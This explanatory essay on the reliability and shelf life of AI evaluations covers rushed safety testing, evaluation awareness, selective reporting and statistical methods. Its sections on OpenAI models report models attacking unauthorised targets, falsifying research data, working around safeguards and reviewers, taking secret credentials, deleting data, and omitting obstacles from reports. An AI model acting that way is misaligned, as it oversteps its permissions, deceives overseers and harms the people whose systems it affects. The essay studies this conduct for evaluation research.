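Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reviewed the alignment assessment in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, apparently with access to Anthropic's internal discussions. The card includes this review. Mythos Preview judged the assessment a fair summary but noted that it was done under time pressure, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The review also says that staff would have liked more time to explain their results on evaluation awareness, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed with these limitations.

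Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the text matched the state of its internal investigations, not whether those investigations had reached the right answer. The review is therefore some evidence that Anthropic disclosed the problems it knew about, but little evidence of what a longer investigation would have found. Mowshowitz also quotes AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who suggests giving the reviewing model deliberately unreasonable summaries to see whether its verdict changes. Until someone runs that test, it's hard to know how much weight the model's approval should carry.

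Anthropic quoted the assessment's conclusion in its launch announcement, that Opus 4.7 is "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". Far fewer people will read the remark about time pressure, which is in a subsection of a 232-page card.

### What gets lost in a hurry

A tester with less time runs fewer tests, which matters most for rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 conversations, a tester who runs 300 conversations has only a 26% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^300). With 3,000 conversations, the chance is 95%. A tester who sees no cases in *n* independent runs can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 runs with no cases, the tester therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, which would mean a great deal of harm from a model with millions of users.

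Hurried testing also weakens elicitation. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build a harness for the model or rerun failed tests, so they often find only the obvious problems. On one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with the standard one. An outside tester with three days is unlikely to build anything similar.

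Bugs in the tasks take time to find because someone has to read the failures. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it reviewed many failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks, some of which relied on tools the model didn't have. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this check highly biased because it examined only failures, so a faulty task that was too easy to pass would have stayed in. METR also tried two other harnesses, but infrastructure problems kept it from running them on exactly the same tasks as the main test.

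Not reading the transcripts can cause a larger error in the other direction. A tester who hadn't had time to look for cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs would have reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours instead of 11.3.

AI can speed up the reading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But the reviewing model can also make mistakes, so someone has to check a sample of its decisions.

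Better access can make up for some of the missing time. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If a tester can read that a model has a 2% chance of giving a forbidden answer, they don't need hundreds of samples to estimate it. This works best for short answers. For a task with hundreds of steps, the tester still has to run the model.

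### What a null result is worth

We can calculate how haste affects a null result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and a test detects it 90% of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability, and the test detects it in 180 of them and misses 20. The other 800 also get a null result, for a total of 820. The chance that a model with a null result has the capability is therefore 20 ÷ 820, or about 2%.

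A hurried test that detects the capability only half the time misses 100 of the 200. Now 900 models get a null result and 100 of them have the capability, so the remaining chance is about 11%. In general, with a starting chance *p* and a detection rate *d*:

chance after a null result = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

| Detection rate | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 9% |
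| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% |

If a test detects a capability only one time in five when the model has it, a null result barely changes the estimate. The estimate also depends on how likely the capability was before the test, and for most capabilities that likelihood rises with each generation of models, so a null result that justified an 11% estimate for last year's model does not justify one that low for this year's.

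Hurrying a test weakens its positive results less than its negative ones, which fits the general rule that successes are stronger evidence than failures. Suppose the hurried and thorough tests both have a 5% false positive rate. A positive result then raises the chance that the model has the capability from 20% to 71% if the test was hurried, and to 82% if it was thorough.

Several hurried tests could replace a thorough one if their misses were independent. If four such tests each detect the capability half the time, four null results leave about a 1.5% chance that the model has the capability. But real testers often work on similar checkpoints under similar limits, and a model that recognises one test may recognise the others. If all four tests have the same blind spot, the other three null results add almost nothing to the first.

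The detection rate is the hardest number to obtain. A tester could estimate it by running the three-day procedure on older models whose abilities longer tests have already established, and counting how often it misses those abilities. That estimate may not hold for newer models. METR (2026) was reassured that testers had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, because this suggested they would also notice something worse. It added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. More days of testing wouldn't settle whether they had, since METR thinks that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

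### Who controls what is published

Even a tester with enough time may not be free to publish what it finds. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

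Other arrangements give the developer at least as much control. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has the final say over which excerpts from outside reports go into its system cards, and Anthropic wrote its own summary of what testers found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's experts rated how severe the testers' findings were and wrote the reports.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies do give it model access and free tokens. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies to invite it to test their models.

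Testers also depend on developers for facts. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI that the company knew of no evidence contradicting the main results and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. If OpenAI had held back a better technique, the published time horizon would be too low and readers couldn't tell.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 independent benchmarks and publishes only the ten most favourable results. On average, its model will appear to lead by about 0.77 standard errors per benchmark. Averaging the ten results reduces the standard error, so the same lead becomes about 2.4 standard errors (0.77 × √10), which most readers would take as real. A reader who can't find out how many comparisons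 the developer ran should give little weight to a small, consistent lead.

### The best of ten equal variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chatbot Arena let developers choose the best of many private variants, which has a similar effect. Suppose ten variants have exactly the same ability, so their scores differ from the true value only by chance. A single score has a 50% chance of being above the true value. The chance that all ten scores fall below some value is the chance for one score raised to the tenth power, so the median for the best of ten is the value that a single score has a 0.5^(1/10), or about 93%, chance of falling below. On a normal curve, that value is 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The average for the best of ten is almost the same, at 1.54 standard errors above.

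On a 400-question test with a true score of 70%, the standard error is 2.3 points. The table shows how much the best variant gains on average from luck alone.

| Variants tested | Average gain in standard errors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.7 |

Haste makes this worse. With only 100 questions, the standard error doubles and the best of ten gains about 7 points.

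Variants usually differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true differences between variants are about as large as the noise, roughly half of the lead is luck. Retesting the winner on new questions and publishing that score instead removes, on average, only the lucky part.

Anthropic selects in a similar way when it tests for dangerous capabilities, but out of caution. It tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, counted all their scores in its assessment, and often reported the highest. Luck then makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release it. Some of the published scores also belong to snapshots the public never used, so they are a poor baseline for measuring a later model's improvement.

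### What short tests can still do

A few days of testing can be enough to find a problem. SecureBio reported GPT-6.2 Astra's low refusal rate to OpenAI four days after getting access, two weeks before it finished its test. AISI measured the drop in Opus 4.6's refusals in three days. A fault that appears in a quarter of attempts will show up in almost any competent test, even a brief one.

Experienced testers can also build on earlier work. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 existing tasks, for which it already had human completion times and results from earlier models. Comparisons with earlier models can remain valid even if some tasks are faulty. When METR removed the seven problematic tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%, so the newer model's lead stayed about the same.

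This advantage lasts only until the tasks become too easy for the models. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cybersecurity evaluations and that harder ones were needed. New tests can take months to build, as AISI's Zero Energy did, and they can be expensive. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require undisclosed software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A longer window before release would do little to solve these problems, because testers need to start building tests long before they see the model.

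Longer windows have a drawback too. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much in 20 business days that testers end up evaluating something quite different from the released version. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues for testing during training instead, because a misaligned model could already do harm inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during safety testing that July, which supports his argument. Testing during training would give outsiders more time, but they would need to check that their findings still held for the final model. AISI did this for Opus 4.6 and told Anthropic that its conclusions seemed to apply to the released version.

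### Testing after release

Testers can keep working after a model's release. OpenAI said it would search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 continuously during deployment and retest its safeguards whenever someone reported one. Outsiders also gain independence, because OpenAI lets them publish tests of a released model without its approval. METR lists 15 evaluation reports and produced three of them without the developer's involvement. Those three covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen.

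Outsiders who test a model after release may be unable to repeat the pre-release test, because the public version usually has filters and doesn't show its full reasoning. They would also find a dangerous capability only after people had begun to use it. Later testing is a good way to correct earlier results but a poor replacement for a test meant to inform the release decision.

Later checks have overturned some published results and left others mostly intact. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4's original system card after a rerun showed that the published cheating rate was far too low. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reran 11 problems the model had solved, this time blocking web pages that had leaked the answers, and the model still solved eight.

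METR's forecast from November 2025 is harder to judge because the later test was too imprecise to confirm it. From the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test, METR projected a worst-case time horizon of about 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. Its main estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, which is consistent with the forecast, but the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 40 hours even before allowing for the dispute over cheating.

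Cases like these can't show how often a hurried test misses something. Testers tend to recheck results that already look doubtful, and a null result from a three-day test rarely gives anyone a reason to recheck it.

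## Which kinds of finding last longest?

Few old results are rechecked, so readers usually have to judge how well a result has aged from the kind of claim it makes. Iacono sorts claims about AI into four classes.

| Class of claim | Examples | How soon it may go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Pass rates, leaderboard positions, statements that AI can or can't do something | Soon after a major new model or a change of harness |
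| Behaviour of a deployed system | Refusals, routing, tool use, cost | Soon after a change to the product, policy or harness |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Types of failure, effects of prompts | Varies, and a pattern may persist when the score changes |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption, workflow | Often later, though the model still matters |

He offers this classification as a reporting aid, not an expiry schedule, and leaves open whether different reviewers would put the same claim in the same class. AISI's Zero Energy range illustrates how fast capability claims expire. The evidence on the other three classes is more mixed, and the last one holds up worst.

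### Misbehaviour in successive OpenAI models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months earlier, on new tests of whether a model respects limits on what it may do.

One test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI planted a second copy of the text in a nearby part of the test infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

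Apollo Research gave Sol and Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and counted how often they falsified data labels. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a denial from an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
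| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

Anyone who had measured Sol's rate of label falsification in July and quoted it in September as typical of OpenAI's best model would have been wrong by a factor of about 200.

A high rate of label falsification like Sol's could reflect a lasting tendency of such models, a quirk of one model, or a behaviour that is possible under the right conditions. It isn't unique to Sol, since Astra still falsifies labels occasionally and sometimes repeats the false claims when a person asks about them. But the rate fell too far for Sol's 36% to describe OpenAI's models in general. The lasting finding is that a released frontier model falsified research data without being told to.

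The behaviour also depends on the situation. Apollo ran Astra another 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. At its earlier rate, we would have expected about 34 cases of falsification.

A zero on one test is weak evidence about how a model will do on a similar one. In both OpenAI's test and AISI's, a model stuck on a hard problem could attack something outside its assignment. Astra never did so in OpenAI's test. AISI gave it difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects unrelated to the challenge, for example by submitting malicious code under a false identity. It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more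 explicitly.

A finding about behaviour therefore lasts longer when it includes the conditions under which the behaviour occurs. For testing Astra's successors, it is still useful to know that a model stuck on a hacking problem may attack outside targets, especially if nobody has told it where the boundary is. The finding that OpenAI's model attacks unauthorised targets 55% of the time was out of date within two months.

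### Tests built around an older model's failures

Some of the improvement between generations comes from how testers choose their questions. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected earlier GPT models to do worse on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat those earlier models.

The effect can be large. Suppose an old model and its successor each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester builds a new test from only the prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and its successor scores 90%, although neither is safer. Real models from the same developer tend to fail on some of the same prompts, which makes the effect smaller.

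OpenAI took some precautions. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. OpenAI also wrote the tests on warnings and the automatic reviewer after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have been trained directly on them. But choosing a scenario because an older model did badly in it still introduces bias, and the planted-target test was based on the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models misbehaved.

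### When the model recognises the test

A better behaviour score may also mean that the new model is better at noticing when it is being tested. Testers usually measure this evaluation awareness by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it couldn't compare Sol with Astra directly. It tested for three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

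OpenAI measured test awareness in more ordinary work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Sol and Astra each redo the final turn, with another model simulating the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. In the original work, which several models had done, the figure was 0.76%.

In the same tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking, 73 times for Sol (0.135% of tasks) and 34 times for Astra (0.063%).

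A simple model helps to show how much of this improvement awareness could explain. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then:

real rate = observed rate ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

Adjusted for how often each model said it was being tested, the real rates are about 0.139% for Sol and 0.069% for Astra, so Astra still misbehaves about half as often. For the rates to be equal, Astra would have had to recognise about 55% of the tasks as tests. OpenAI ran a similar check that excluded every task in which either model expressed awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags.

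The same reasoning applies to the falsified labels. Even if Astra recognised half of Apollo's tests, its real rate would be about 0.34%. To have a real rate of 36%, it would have had to recognise more than 99.5% of them.

So expressed awareness can't explain most of Astra's improvement, though unexpressed awareness might explain more. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized", and it also looked for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. Transformer points out that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than earlier models and can do more without writing its reasoning down, which makes it less reassuring when Astra doesn't express awareness. The best evidence would come from suppressing the awareness and repeating the test. When Anthropic did something like this with Claude Opus 4.8, deception and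 cooperation with misuse rose only modestly.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking simulation, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they weren't real, the 12% would overstate the danger. But a model that believes it is in a test may still do harm. AISI notes that in real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

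OpenAI suggests treating tests that a model reasons about in this way much like contaminated ones. The comparison is useful, but contamination usually raises a score, while awareness can shift a behavioural result in either direction.

### The same score from a more aware model

Behaviour scores mostly stopped improving with GPT-6.2 Astra. In statements quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, showed still more signs of evaluation awareness, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a sign that alignment got worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

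The simple model above partly supports him. If a tester observes misbehaviour in 1% of runs, the real rate is about 1.1% when the AI model recognises a tenth of the tests, 2% when it recognises half, and 10% when it recognises nine-tenths. A modest rise in awareness therefore makes little difference unless awareness is already high. We can't tell which case applies to GPT-6.2 Astra without knowing how often it recognises a test without saying so.

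Newer models don't reliably score better on behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's behaviour was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than that of the older Mythos Preview. It also found that when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, its internal activity indicated that it was aware of overstepping.

### Failure patterns and remedies

Findings about how models fail seem to outlast findings about how often they fail. OpenAI tested its models in simulated office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of tests and Astra in 3.4%. For both models, the most common problem was unauthorised transactions, followed by leaked data and then unauthorised messages to outsiders. Someone who had used Sol's results to decide what to watch for in Astra would have had the right priorities,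 but would have expected a failure rate several times too high.

The replayed Codex tasks show a similar pattern. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to overeagerness and to models assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Astra's serious failures fit that description. In one, while investigating duplicate notifications, it took a secret access token from a running service to read Slack messages. One part of a stable pattern can still change, however. Most kinds of flag became less frequent with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent.

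Findings about remedies appear to go out of date sooner. OpenAI also ran the office tests with a confirmation policy, instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Model | Unintended outcomes without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
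| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

A researcher who tested only the three GPT-5.6 models would have found that the policy prevented about 60% of unintended outcomes, and the similar results would have looked like a successful replication. With Astra, the policy prevented 12%. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, which probably left fewer unintended outcomes for the policy to prevent. Astra leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%).

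The overall effect stayed in the same direction but changed in size. Models from one generation share much of their training, so agreement between them is weak evidence about the next generation. Agreement between models from different developers or different years would be better evidence that a remedy will keep working.

### The slowdown among experienced developers

Iacono suggests that findings about people and institutions may stay informative for longer than capability scores. METR's studies of software developers are an exception.

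*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

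Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

Becker and colleagues warned that their result didn't rule out AI being useful in other settings or future models speeding up the same developers. The developers already knew the projects well, and the projects were demanding, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code and high standards for contributions.

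An earlier trial suggests that the setting mattered at least as much as the date. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time they spent on it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The tools dated from the summer of 2024 and were older than those in METR's trial, so comparing the two results by date alone would suggest that AI tools got worse.

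### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

For the returning developers, the estimate changed from 19% slower to 18% faster. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the change is about 2.3 standard errors on a log scale, which chance alone would rarely produce. But the ten who came back may differ from the six who didn't, and METR believes the new data are an unreliable measure of AI's effect.

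The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part because of this. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

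Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on six out of every ten tasks and 50% on the other four, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The true average saving is 23%. If developers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment measures 16%. If they hold back all of them, it measures 5%.

METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

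The figures still spread without their caveats. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that claimed METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That number comes from ten people, and its confidence interval includes zero.

The 19% slowdown thus became a poor guide to current tools within about a year, and the change in developers' habits also made the original method hard to repeat. The gap between developers' estimated and actual time savings may last longer. METR still warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable, although its follow-up doesn't report a new measurement of the gap. A company that wants to know whether AI saves its programmers time in 2026 shouldn't rely on either the 2025 slowdown or the programmers' own estimates.

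### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a larger trial on a question with higher stakes. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

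The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

People with AI did better on some other measures. They succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of people with AI reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

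The null result on the main outcome is weak evidence even about mid-2025 models, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If a doubling and no effect seemed equally likely beforehand, a non-significant result still leaves about a 40% chance of a doubling, assuming a 5% false positive rate. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%.

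The trial provides even less evidence about the most capable models of 2026. Later models could exceed its upper estimate of 2.62, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier AI. The models available to participants changed even during the trial, with GPT-5 added in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last.

The trial is more useful for what it suggests about why AI didn't help more:

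- **Errors in the models' answers.** On the task that involved assembling DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Later models can reduce such errors, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that already do.
- **Hands-on skill.** Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better written answers may do little for someone who needs to see how an experienced person handles cells, though better use of video or images might.
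- **The users' own skill.** In the group with AI, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone didn't solve the problem.

A much better score on a written biology test in 2026 is evidence that the first obstacle has shrunk, but only weak evidence about the other two. The models in the trial already did very well on such tests, and the models in METR's first trial did very well on programming tests. The people using them in both trials still didn't get the benefit that experts had forecast.

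The results for the internet group may stay useful longest, because they don't depend on any AI model. They indicate that about 6 or 7 in 100 novices can complete the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, and anyone planning a repeat can use that rate to work out how many people to recruit. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 400 people in each group, compared with the 75 or so that Hong and colleagues had.

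## How can old and new results be combined?

Suppose an older model solved 30 of 100 tasks last year, and its successor has solved 12 of 15 similar tasks. The new result describes the current model, but with only 15 tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. The old result is more precise but describes a different model. A tester can combine the results by putting both models on a common scale, giving the old result less weight, or adjusting it for progress since the test.

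### One scale for models and tests

The ECI can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The predicted score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, *a*, determines how fast the score rises as models improve. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

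| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The equation is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. The log-odds of the expected score are *a* × (*C* − *D*), so each extra ECI point raises them by the same amount, *a*. The frontier gains about 14 ECI points a year, which would take a model from 39% to about two-thirds on WeirdML and from 25% to 86% on ARC-AGI.

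Models that have taken both an old and a new test let us compare models that have taken only one of them. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 30% on the old test and a middle one scores 80%, which puts the middle model 22 points ahead on the ability scale. On the new test, the middle model scores 20% and a new one scores 60%, a lead of 18 points. The new model is therefore about 40 points ahead of the old one, although they share no test.

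One shared model isn't enough in practice, because nobody knows the slopes in advance. If the new test had a slope of 0.2, the same scores would put the new model only 9 points ahead of the middle one. Estimating a new test's slope and difficulty takes at least two models of different ability with scores on both tests, and more models to reduce the effect of chance.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then had a computer adjust them all together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The current ECI uses a newer statistical method that also gives each model a range of plausible values. Neither version uses release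 dates, so a model isn't rated higher just for being newer.

### What breaks the links

A model that scores near 0% or 100% on a benchmark does almost nothing to link that benchmark to others. On a test with a difficulty of 100 and a slope of 0.1, models with capability scores of 150 and 160 should score 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference that a single faulty question could hide. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of very hard new benchmarks, because hardly any model has yet scored well on them.

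Linking also fails when a field's tests overlap little with other benchmarks. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 and refit the whole scale to produce a cybersecurity score, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

A link between old and new results can be false if two different tests share a name. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks. Differences in set-up are harder to handle, because many scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two GPQA Diamond scores, 55% and 65%, are 0.42 apart in log-odds. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that gap corresponds to about 4 ECI points, or more than three months of frontier progress. The model's overall ECI would change less, because it also depends on other benchmarks.

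The equation also fits specialised models less well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A recent result on a specific skill is usually better evidence about that skill than the ECI is.

The scale is most useful for comparing models released years apart, or for judging how far an old study's model was from the frontier, as Gringras and Salahshoor did. Epoch's updates shift ECI values slightly, so both values in a comparison should come from the same edition.

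### Counting old results for less

If the old and new models took the same kind of test, a tester can use the old result at reduced weight. A standard way to do this is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen developed in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000) for medical studies that follow similar earlier ones.

The likelihood of a set of results is how probable they would be at each possible true success rate. The method raises the likelihood of the old results to a power, *w*, between 0 and 1. The old results have no effect when *w* is 0 and count as much as new ones when *w* is 1. When *w* is 0.1, ten old tasks count as much as one new task.

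For pass-or-fail results, the calculation is short, as *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows. If every success rate seemed equally plausible before any testing (a uniform prior), then:

estimate = (1 + new successes + *w* × old successes) ÷ (2 + new tasks + *w* × old tasks)

With 12 successes in 15 new tasks and 30 in 100 old ones, this becomes (13 + 30*w*) ÷ (17 + 100*w*).

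| Weight on the old result | New tasks the old result is worth | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76% | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 59% | 9 points |
| 0.2 | 20 | 51% | 8 points |
| 1 | 100 | 37% | 4 points |

The last row has the smallest stated uncertainty but is almost certainly wrong. If the current model's true success rate were 37%, its chance of solving 12 or more of 15 tasks would be less than one in a thousand. The method assumes that both models have the same success rate and only reduces the weight of the old results, so its error bar doesn't show that the old and new results conflict.

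Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, derive a guide value for the weight. Adapted to a success rate, it is roughly:

*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + 2*t*²*n* ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)))

Here *n* is the number of old tasks, *p* is the old success rate, and *t* is how much true success rates typically vary from one model version to another. If they vary by 10 percentage points (*t* = 0.1), the guide value for our example is about 0.1. If they vary by 5 points, it is 0.3.

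A larger old test gets a smaller weight per task. With *t* = 0.1, 100 old tasks are worth 9.5 new ones, and 1,000 old tasks are worth only 10.4. This is because a huge old benchmark can measure the old model almost perfectly but can't show how much the new model differs from it.

Estimating *t* requires results from several earlier versions, which testers often don't have. Ibrahim and Chen recommend repeating the analysis with several weights. In our example, raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers the estimate from 76% to 59%, so a tester should report both estimates or collect more data.

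Another option is to estimate the weight from how well the old and new results agree, as *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes. In our example, the new results are about 250 times as likely with a weight of 0 as with a weight of 1, so the method would give the old test almost no weight, which seems right here. With only a few new tasks, though, the method could easily miss a large change in the model.

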